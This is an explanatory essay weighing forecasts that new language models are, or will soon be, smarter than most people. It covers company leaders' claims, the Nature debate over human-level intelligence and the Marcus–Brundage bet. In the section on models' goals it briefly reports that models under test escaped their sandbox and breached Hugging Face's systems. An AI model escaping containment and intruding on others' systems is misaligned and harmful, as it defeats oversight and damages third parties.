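# Will the next language models be clearly smarter than most people? Forecasts, criteria and evidence

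## What the prediction says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Company heads and commentators have repeatedly predicted that the next model will be clearly smarter than most people, including its critics.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, raised the idea on 7 February 2025. He was speaking on a panel at the Technical University of Berlin to an audience of 1,200, according to *The Age of AI* (2025), an account by BIFOLD, the research institute that co-hosted the event. Altman asked who felt smarter than GPT-4, a model OpenAI had released two years before, and some people raised their hands. Fewer did when he asked who expected still to be smarter than GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, according to Windows Central's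 *Sam Altman doubts he'll be smarter than GPT-5*. Altman said, "I don't think I'm going to be smarter than GPT-5." He said this did not sadden him, because such a model would let researchers do things they could not do before.

He had made a more general forecast at Stanford University in spring 2024, when he told students that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4 and that GPT-6 could be a lot smarter than GPT-5. He claimed "a high degree of scientific certainty" for this. His confidence rests on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data or model size grows. He expected the gains to extend beyond one subject or test, saying the models would be "smarter in the general sense", according to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024).

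Altman compared models with other models at Stanford and the next model with people in Berlin. The second claim does not follow from the first, because each model can be much better than the last without being smarter than most people. Checking the Berlin claim would require measuring both models and people, but Altman gave no test in either place. The show of hands was not a test, since it only recorded how students and researchers at a technical university rated themselves, and they are not a representative sample of adults.

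The habit continued after GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across the range of mental abilities. He left users to decide whether Astra fits the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 1 December, Altman predicted on stage in Las Vegas that nothing known in the universe will be smarter than OpenAI's next class of models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

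### Language models and their generations

A large language model is built around a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with text from web pages, books and computer code, which engineers split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. If the network gave that token probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, so a probability of 0.5 produces an error of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 an error of about 4.6. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

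That stage is pre-training. To predict the next word well in the middle of a physics textbook, a program needs something that works like knowledge of physics. Part of the dispute is over how closely it resembles that knowledge.

A pre-trained model only continues text, so companies train it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers, and problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code. Many recent models also write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer. This takes more test-time compute, the computing power used while a model works on an answer rather than during training. The same model can pass or fail the same question depending on how long its operator lets it run, which matters for any comparison with people.

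A "generation" was once a fairly simple idea. GPT-2 (2019) was a scaled-up GPT-1, with roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the data. GPT-3 (2020) went from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion. OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4, and outsiders have had less information since. Companies now seem to use the term for a new and bigger pre-training run. Google called the run behind its next generation its most ambitious yet, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). Axios reported that Astra came out of OpenAI's largest training run, which used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic.

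Version numbers are a poor guide to how capable a model is. In July 2026 Google announced Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of its lighter and faster models, while the heavier Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing after missing a June launch.

"GPT-5" was an even vaguer label when the Berlin audience voted on it in February. According to Beebom's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI wanted at the time to merge its GPT line with its o-series, models that reason at length before they answer. At Stanford, Altman had called the future model "GPT 5 or whatever we call that". The GPT-5 released in August 2025 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chose between them, so it is unclear which of these the listeners who kept a hand up should be compared with.

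A company can also save the next whole version number for a bigger improvement or use it early for a small one, so a forecast about "the next model" can come true or fail because of a marketing decision. Companies have less control over dates and scores on a fixed test.

The main releases since GPT-4 are these:

- 2023: GPT-4 (OpenAI, March) and Gemini 1.0 (Google, December)
- 2024: Claude 3 (Anthropic, March), GPT-4o (OpenAI, May) and o1-preview, the first of the o-series (OpenAI, September)
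- 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March), Claude 4 (Anthropic, May), GPT-5 (OpenAI, August) and Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November)
- 2026: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 (Anthropic, by early September), GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) and Gemini 4 (Google, by early December)

September is the latest possible date for the two Claude models, because they already had a list price, which Astra matched, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Gemini 4 comes in versions named Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, all available by 3 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both updated their models in November. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are usually called frontier models.

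### Four different claims

"Smarter than people" can mean at least four things.

1. Smarter than the typical person, which here means the median adult: half of adults do better on the ability in question and half do worse.
2. Smarter than the model's critics. Many of them are academics, engineers or writers, who would probably beat the median adult on most written tests.
3. Smarter than experts in their own fields: better than accountants at accounts and better than chemists at chemistry.
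4. Smarter than any human: better than the best living person, whatever the task.

Speakers often switch between these comparisons. At Stanford the interviewer reminded Altman that he had once defined AGI as software with the competence of a median human, and Altman called that definition "too loose". Elsewhere in the talk he spoke of moving from school-level to "PhD level intelligence", which is a claim about experts. In the last question, a student asked whether he was scared of building something smarter than any human could be. He said he was, and added that society is already far smarter than any one person in it. His answer introduces another comparison, with humanity as a whole, since a model could outperform every living person individually and still be less capable than all of them working together.

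News reports tend to obscure the differences between forecasts. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) compares two. Altman would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no models that do "things that we ourselves cannot do". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027. A single scientific discovery beyond human reach would fulfil Altman's forecast, even if the system that made it were bad at everything else, whereas Amodei's requires AI to beat humans across a broad range of abilities. The article nevertheless treats Altman as the slightly less optimistic of the two, as if both men had forecast the same event and differed about the year.

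If the four claims are applied to a single task, a model that has passed the experts has also passed the typical person. This doesn't follow across many tasks, because a model can be far above people on some abilities and below them on others that people find easy. Researchers call this jaggedness. In a September 2025 interview with the German broadcaster Welt, available on Dailymotion, Altman said GPT-5 was "in many ways" already smarter than he was, but that it could not do a lot of things that humans do easily. Whether that meets the Berlin prediction depends on how forecasts are scored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scores 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. That is strong evidence about how the model compares with mathematicians, but it doesn't show how well the model would handle an everyday task such as sorting someone's receipts.

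For example, OpenAI says Astra can fill out a draft tax return from a W-2, the form on which a US employer reports a worker's wages. Suppose it does this quickly and without a mistake, while the typical adult needs an evening and gets a line wrong. The model would then be smarter than the typical person on this task. It would probably also be smarter on it than a linguist who has spent years criticising language models, since linguists have no special skill with tax forms.

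Suppose the customer moved to another state in June, rents out a room and has lost some of the paperwork. A good accountant would notice a missing figure and call to ask. If the model puts in a plausible number instead, it has done worse than an expert, though it may still have done better than the customer would have done alone. If it misreads a crumpled form that the customer could read easily, it has done worse than a typical person on that step, even though it did better on the rest of the job.

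The comparison with critics is also odd because it doesn't show whether their criticism is right. A critic's argument about language models can be sound or unsound regardless of whether the critic or the model would score higher on an exam.

### "Smarter", "across domains" and "clearly"

Even with the comparison fixed on the typical person, three parts of the prediction need pinning down.

The single word "smarter" works fairly well for people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test, for example, tends to do well on number puzzles too. Psychologists express this pattern as a statistical factor called the general factor, or *g*. The pattern may not hold for language models. "Smarter" also covers several things, including knowing a lot, learning something unfamiliar quickly, and getting a job done. Language models have a large advantage in knowledge,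 since their training text would take a person many lifetimes to read. It is less clear how they compare with people on the other two. Altman also separated intelligence from its effects at Stanford, when he said he could imagine PhD-level intelligence in every area and no detectable change in world economic growth for years afterwards.

"Across domains" doesn't specify which domains count, or whether the model has to outperform people in all of them or only on average. Suppose a model beats the median adult on 95 tasks out of 100 and does very badly on the other five. Its average is far above the typical person's, and a supporter would say the prediction has come true. A sceptic would ask which five. If they include reading a clock face, or remembering on Thursday what a colleague asked for on Monday, "smarter across domains" sounds wrong, whatever the average. Someone also has to decide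 whether to count tasks that need a body, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is easy for most adults but impossible for a language model without a robot.

"Clearly" refers partly to the size of the lead and partly to reliability, which means getting a task right every time. Small error rates add up over a long job. A model that gets each step right nine times in ten will finish ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), if the errors are independent and nothing catches them. People make mistakes too, so this figure means little without a human baseline, meaning the scores of a described group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. The lead should also be clear to people who doubted it beforehand, and supporters and doubters would have to agree on the test before seeing the result.

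Some hold that new models already surpass most people clearly enough for the prediction to be correct. Others think bigger language models will not reach that level, or that models and people cannot be ranked on a common scale. They disagree about what evidence would be conclusive, how models compare with ordinary people on tests and at paid work, what scaling trends imply about timing, and how much to trust forecasts given their past record.

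## The case that new models clearly surpass most people

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary by Chen, Belkin and two colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, makes the fullest argument that language models have already reached human level. The four, who work in philosophy, machine learning and linguistics, conclude that current models have general intelligence in whatever sense individual people have it. That is a weaker claim than that the models are smarter than most people, but much of their evidence also supports the stronger one.

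### From behaviour to general intelligence

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, contains extracts from an argument that starts from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". The argument uses clear cases instead of an exact threshold, on the grounds that any such threshold would be arbitrary. For example, people have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator lacks it, however well it calculates.

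A calculator lacks breadth, meaning ability across domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. The authors also require depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. According to Johnson, who summarised the article for the University of California, they do not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human way of thinking, or superhuman ability. They see no reason to expect a machine to be perfect or to master every field, since no person does either.

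They sort the evidence into three levels:

1. Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. Expert level: gold-medal results at international olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make.

The authors count the first two levels as reached, citing for the first an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. In February they did not claim the third level. In September OpenAI disclosed a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model had generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which reports this, points out that the internal model is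 more capable than Astra, so the discovery is not evidence about the publicly available model.

Concluding from these results that the models are intelligent is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it accounts for the facts better than its rivals do. People infer that someone understands from what that person says and does, without looking inside their head, and Chen and colleagues want the same standard for machines. No single result settles the matter, but each new kind of success makes the rival explanations harder to believe. For example, leaked answers might explain a high score on one exam, but they are a poor explanation for good results on fresh problems in a dozen fields.

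Supporters can extend this argument to most people fairly easily. The median adult could not win an olympiad medal or solve PhD-level problems in even one subject, and the models do both. If the paper's domains are a fair sample of intelligence, the models are ahead on much of it. The argument is weakest for creative and practical reasoning, where the expert level requires only competence. Most adults are also competent at practical reasoning, so a model that reaches this level is not necessarily ahead of them.

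The point about universality is also a weaker defense of the models than it seems. It covers gaps in subjects like Mongolian tax law, which almost no one knows, but not failures at tasks that nearly every literate adult can do. Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) gives miscounting the letters in a word as an example of a simple failure. A few such failures are compatible with general intelligence, but they count directly against the claim that a model surpasses most people across the board.

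Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noticed that the authors' definition of general intelligence conflicts with their reply to critics who say intelligence needs a body. The authors argued that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. But they defined general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, and some of those involve controlling a body, so the alien might be intelligent and still fail the definition. They could restrict the definition to tasks that need no body, but then "almost all" human tasks would cover less than it first appeared to.

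### Four of the objections they answer

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. Four of them matter most for a comparison with ordinary people.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) answers the criticism that language models only recombine their training text by pointing out that models have solved new, unpublished mathematical problems. If models only recombined text, they should fail on problems unlike any they had seen. Critics who hold this view call the models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, who described a language model as a system for stitching together bits of language it has observed. In the 2025 paper's example, a model often produces "fire" after "smoke" because the two words frequently occur together as cause and effect in its training text.

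That reply was open to doubt in February. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one reader quoted a paper on AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the paper, the right expert could easily have solved any of them, and several earlier AI solutions had turned out to be in the literature already. Another reader argued that models can interpolate, or fill in between known examples, but cannot extrapolate beyond them, and so saw no reason to expect original proofs. A third answered that the distinction is hard to apply, because text can vary in so many ways at once that almost any new input lies outside the range of the training examples.

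The computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof is much stronger evidence that models can produce original proofs, but it doesn't settle whether they understand what they are doing. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* similarly argues that the "stochastic parrot" criticism is refuted on some readings and still valid on others, and that people keep confusing these readings because nobody defined the phrase clearly. The prediction that models will outperform most people depends mainly on the readings that concern performance.

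**Models have no goals of their own.** The authors accept that models typically act only when a user gives them a task. They compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked, and say that such a system would still be intelligent. Will Conner, another Daily Nous commenter, thought this argument was much too hasty. He found it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting while pursuing them. A Leiter Reports reader argued that in an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so someone has to work out what is worth doing, and if the user does that, the general intelligence belongs to the user.

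This may be partly the companies' choice, as a later commenter suggested, since customers want predictable products and a model with its own aims would be a safety risk. There is also evidence that models can take initiative nobody wanted. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and breached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, as Axios reported. Even so, comparing a model to an oracle concedes a major limitation. An adult in a kitchen who notices that a pan is about to boil over turns down the heat, whereas an oracle would have to wait for someone to ask about the pan.

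**Models state falsehoods confidently.** The authors say these errors, usually called hallucinations, are becoming rarer, and that people also confidently assert false memories and biases. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single invented fact rules out intelligence, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of error are equally harmful. Elisa Freschi, also writing at Daily Nous, objected that models' mistakes are completely different from people's. Another reader added that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge is thin, and would probably make her errors there.

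*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes an experiment that supports the second point. Researchers asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give a confident rating even when the material explicitly flagged the uncertainty. The study appeared in 2025, so it tested older models than Astra. Still, most adults hold back in such cases without much effort, and a count of correct answers would miss that ability.

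**Models learn inefficiently.** Children pick up a concept from a few examples, whereas models need vast amounts of data. One reply is that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. That is true of playing strength, but most people would call the faster learner smarter, and the prediction is that models will be smarter than most people. The slower learner would also be at a disadvantage if the game changed.

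A better reply to this objection than the chess analogy is that models need much of their training data only once, and can then pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a single prompt. According to AGI Society, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. If quick learning means adapting to a new task within one session, the objection is weaker than it was in February.

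### What the critics' replies damage

Several critics object to inferring general intelligence from behaviour. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) denies that people and models are comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, so when a person behaves intelligently, there is no rival to intelligence as the explanation. People designed and built language models, and know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without appealing to intelligence. To establish general intelligence, he would want evidence of behaviour that the mechanism alone cannot fully explain.

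Vannacci is right that what people know about a system's origins should affect what they infer from its behaviour, which weakens the authors' demand for identical treatment. But his standard looks impossible to meet. Any computer program's behaviour follows from its mechanism, so no program could pass, although he says that artificial general intelligence is not impossible in principle. Engineers can also know how they trained a network without knowing what it learned to do. Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Biologists can explain how natural selection shaped the brain, but that is no reason to conclude that people aren't intelligent.

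The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the objection harder to answer by imagining a gigantic look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible conversation. The table would give perfect answers and have no intelligence at all, so good answers alone cannot prove intelligence. Such a table could never exist, because 50,000 possible tokens allow about 10^470 different sequences of 100 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin grants that the table is impossibly large but says its size doesn't matter, because the example shows what is conceivable.

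This works as a point about definitions, but it is a weaker objection to an inference to the best explanation, which only has to be better than the rival explanations that could actually be true. A real system must produce its answers with far less storage than the table, so it has to work many of them out in some way. Maudlin replied that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be much smaller than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

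Critics make the same complaint about Chen and colleagues. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their claim to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. Anyone who rejects functionalism will think the argument begs the question, because it assumes that a machine which performs the right functions is intelligent. The charge is fair if Chen and colleagues treat good behaviour as what intelligence consists of, but less fair if they treat it as evidence of intelligence, as they say they do, since evidence can be outweighed. Either way, the charge doesn't affect the comparison of results, because a model could draft a better letter than most adults whether or not functionalism is true.

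A modest version of Maudlin's point about background knowledge does affect that comparison. The paper is right that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models have supplied, but they have a good reason to. Human abilities tend to go together, so someone who can hold a sensible conversation can almost certainly also count the chairs in the room and remember who is sitting in them. Language models' abilities are more uneven, which makes it riskier to judge the rest from a short sample of behaviour, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence from them than from a person.

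Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also published a short reply in *Nature*, make a similar argument about benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. They say that artificial general intelligence originally meant flexible competence in new environments, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened it to broad success on tests. Companies can train models on the tests or close imitations of them, so scores may overstate how well a model handles anything slightly different. This weakens the expert level of evidence, much of which consists of exams and competitions. Their argument about mathematics is weaker now, though. They dismissed the AI proofs available at the time as rapid recombination of existing techniques, on problems that were sometimes merely obscure. The charge of obscurity does not apply to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the best known in mathematics.

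Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, noted that judges sometimes decide cases for political or practical reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. Models train on the opinions, so they miss these motives and reason about cases like law students. One reader reasonably asked whether this was a lack of intelligence or just ignorance. The typical adult doesn't know how appeal judges really decide cases either, so Leiter's example counts against the claim that models match experts but has little bearing on how they compare with most people.

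*Turing cycles*, a short post on the website fecundity.com, objects to the question in the *Nature* headline. It describes human-level intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. The post also complains that the *Nature* piece switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people associate with science-fiction robots and superintelligence. These points weaken the headline and any claim that a single yes or no could settle the matter, but models and people can still be compared one ability at a time.

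*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) reports that scores on intelligence tests fail to predict which models people prefer or which do best on real tasks, and it proposes measuring generality instead. The half of the *Nature* case that concerns breadth would still hold, because it depends on how many kinds of task a model can handle. Anyone claiming that models surpass most people would then need to list both the tasks where models do better and those where ordinary adults do.

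### What company leaders claimed

Company leaders have made bolder statements with much less argument. When Altman said in September 2025 that GPT-5 was in many ways smarter than he was, he compared the model with one person and gave no test. The closest he came to giving a criterion was for superintelligence. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he told the newspaper Die Welt that in a couple of years AI might make "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own", and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. It would be hard to show that humans could never have made a given discovery. And since the typical adult makes no scientific discoveries, meeting the criterion would be little evidence of how a model compares with most people at anything else.

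Around the launch of Astra in September 2026, Brockman told reporters "I think we're there", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Constantin reports that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. By that definition, Brockman's claim was at least as strong as the prediction that the next models will be clearly smarter than most people. But at the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

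Brockman was more careful in an interview recorded before the announcement. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that one of three models (the previous one, Astra or the next one) would cross most people's threshold for AGI. This is a forecast that most people will soon agree AGI has arrived. Because it covers three generations of models, it could be right even if Astra falls short. Earlier in 2026 he had been more definite about the technology, saying that the debate over how far text models could go was over and that they would "go to AGI", according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

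Brockman gave some reasons for being impressed. He said the model's ability to operate ordinary software with a screen, keyboard and mouse had crossed a threshold for him. OpenAI staff had also spent much of the year writing detailed instructions to show models how the company does things, and found that a number of these now made Astra's work worse, because it could find better approaches by itself. This suggests that the model needs less guidance than its predecessors. These observations compare Astra with earlier models and with Brockman's expectations, not with a typical adult.

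Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared within days of the launch that "AGI has arrived," according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He made the claim in a post on the social network X, and AI researchers were soon arguing about it, according to Kanchwala, in *'AGI Has Arrived'*. Huang had already declared the arrival of AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. He has a commercial interest in the claim. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia chips, and Revell reports that another 400,000 are on the way.

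AGI Society, which works on general intelligence and runs a journal on the subject, found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI had published many scores for Astra, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Either man could have named a score and said what the median adult gets on the same tasks. Without such a comparison, their statements are evidence of what two well-informed people with a stake in the answer believe, and add little to the argument in *Nature*.

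### A programmer who changed his mind

George Hotz, who blogs as geohot and develops the neural network software tinygrad, has less to gain from saying that models are better than he is. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (30 November 2026), he says he used to think that progress would level off. At the time of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, he reasoned that the training data was mediocre by construction, so the models would be too. "In retrospect, that was dumb," he writes. He now expects companies to fix the practice tasks they train models on, and sees a lot of room for models to learn more from less data.

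Four comparisons changed his mind. The latest version of Astra often writes a better small block of code than he would. When he gave several models the first week's assignment from a programming course, only Astra passed every hidden test, and its code was a third as long as its rivals'. Google's Gemini Neon outperforms him at writing GPU kernels, the small programs that run directly on graphics chips. He also had Claude Fable 5.2 direct a group of Claude Opus models to build a server, and the server performed better than one he could have built himself, "at least with any sort of time control".

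Hotz's account is better evidence than a show of hands because he knows the work well, had expected the opposite, and reports some measurable results, such as hidden tests and the speed of a program. But it is one person's account of tasks he picked himself, with no independent judge. The course assignment compares models only with each other, since he doesn't report doing it himself. A team of models built the server, while he was working alone, and his remark about time control leaves open that he could match them given enough time.

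Hotz's post is useful evidence for the claim that models are smarter than their critics, because he used to doubt them and now says they outperform him at his own trade. It is much less useful for comparing models with the typical person. The median adult can't write a GPU kernel at all, so models passed most people at this kind of programming long before they passed Hotz. His post shows that the models' lead over ordinary adults at programming has grown very large, which few people disputed.

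Hotz's comparisons can't show that the models' lead extends beyond programming. Programming is unusually favourable to language models because computers can check the results automatically, so companies can train models on huge numbers of problems with reliable feedback. Calming a frightened patient or working out why a child has stopped eating lunch doesn't provide such reliable feedback. Hotz's title is about being smarter in general, but he reports models beating him only at coding. He doesn't report trying them on anything that most adults do better than a professional programmer.

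## The case that bigger language models will not get there

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, suspected that OpenAI's new model would do best in fields such as programming, where a computer can check the answers, and would have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is a leading sceptic and one of the three critics who called the rumours of AGI's arrival exaggerated. He has argued for years that a system that learns by predicting text never acquires a stable model of the world. If he is right, each new model will impress people at first and then make the same kinds of mistake as the one before.

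### Fluent text without a model of the world

Marcus laid out the argument in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, on the Communications of the ACM blog, before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. He guaranteed that the model would blow people's minds. He also predicted a lot of excitement, followed by a more careful look by scientists and then the recognition that many problems remained.

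His reason was GPT-4's design, which, from the rumours he had heard, was essentially GPT-3's with more parameters and more data. He thought that design could not build internal models of how the world works. Someone who hears that a friend left her keys in a coat and then lent the coat to her brother keeps track of the situation and can answer new questions about it. A program that has only learned which words tend to follow which has no such model to use, so it will do well on questions that resemble its training text but fail unpredictably on others.

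Marcus turned this into seven predictions. Six were that GPT-4 would make baffling errors, reason unreliably, invent facts fluently, produce output that other programs could not depend on, fall short of general intelligence, and remain hard to align with what people want. The seventh was that language models would be only part of the solution, and that within a decade researchers would shift from making them bigger to combining them with other techniques, including explicit knowledge and planning tools. The seventh prediction matters most now, since OpenAI replaced GPT-4 long ago.

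The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar view just after GPT-4 came out. He argued in *What Will Transformers Transform?* that people mistake performance for competence. When a program does one thing well, they assume it can do as much as a person who did that thing well, although its competence may be far narrower than any human's. He cited an exchange about a table that would not fit in a car, in which ChatGPT said the table was too small and agreed that a smaller car might help. He had also asked ChatGPT how to make a newer Mac run instructions that his own software had just written into memory. It gave a clear explanation that it said was for the newer machine but that was accurate only for the older kind.

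Brooks thought such systems knew how words go together but had no way to connect them to things. He compared this to hearing Klingon with nothing to go on but the sound. "GPT-n cannot reason, and it has no model of the world," he wrote, meaning any *n*. If a GPT ever seemed to produce something original, he argued, the originality would come from some other engine attached to it. But after watching decades of AI hype come to nothing, he wondered whether his own skepticism was just pattern matching.

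As a flat statement about every future GPT, the claim has not held up. A system that proves new theorems about famous problems is reasoning in any sense relevant to a comparison with the typical adult, unless the reasoning comes from something companies have added to the language model since 2023. Marcus's version is harder to dismiss because it is largely about reliability. A model can reason well on many problems and still fail unpredictably.

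### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

A forecast that every model will disappoint on closer inspection is hard to refute, because someone can always find another mistake. Marcus accepted a much better test on 30 December 2024, when he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

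If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage should take the bet only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20/22, or about 91%. Both men have since pledged to donate their sums whoever wins, so the outcome now determines only who picks the charity.

A panel of judges will decide the result by asking whether each task is feasible with modest resources, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so AI doesn't fail a task just because nobody tried it. Ten separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so the result wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

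They describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as needing expert ability, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. The following levels are in the order of their list.

| Task | Level | Hardest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | Knowing when to laugh, and inventing nothing |
| Read a new novel and answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | Reliably going beyond the literal text |
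| Write short biographies and obituaries | Ordinary adult | New York Times length and quality |
| Learn almost any new video game | Ordinary adult | Hours at most to learn it, then original puzzles |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | Expert | No invented cases |
| Write over 10,000 lines of code from a plain description | Expert | No bugs |
| Write fiction and non-fiction books | Exceptional | Pulitzer standard with little or no human help |
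| Write screenplays | Exceptional | Oscar standard with little or no human help |
| Make scientific discoveries | Exceptional | Nobel standard with little or no human help |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Exceptional | Success on 20 papers out of 20 |

Because the threshold is eight tasks, an AI that did all six of the ordinary and expert tasks perfectly would still need two of the exceptional ones. Marcus could therefore win the bet even if AI had matched the typical person on every listed task that a typical person can do. A reader who commented on the bet expected AI to be much smarter than the average human by 2027 and still thought Marcus had got a good deal. In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 early forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance. The first four tasks are the most relevant to whether AI will be clearly smarter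 than most people, though few adults could meet the standard for the obituary task.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, posted on 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks in the bet. The next day he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. Marcus is a party to the bet, and the judges have not ruled.

His count looks least secure on the proofs. The task originally covered arbitrary proofs from the literature, but after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage softened it to 20 papers that rely on theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics, or close to them. Willison (2026) reported that in August OpenAI used an internal version of Astra to solve ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, at under $2,000 each. OpenAI published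 versions of the proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step. Astra then formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes proof in September.

OpenAI's own models had found these proofs, whereas the bet is about papers by other people. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried without success. Still, a system that can formalise a new proof of a famous problem should probably be able to formalise an ordinary published paper. Litt has changed his own position considerably, and in August he conceded a separate bet that AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

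The same results are relevant to the discovery task, but less decisive. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and the judges would have to decide whether settling a famous question counts as a "paradigm-shifting" discovery in science, and how much human involvement is too much when people choose the problem.

For video games, the closest evidence comes from the puzzle set ARC-AGI-3. Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of its levels, according to a post by the ARC Prize organisation that Marcus reproduced, but the puzzles are small. Claude has also finished *Pokémon Red*, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, an August post on the Effective Altruism Forum, but that game is decades old and players have written about it extensively. Neither result shows that a model can master almost any new game.

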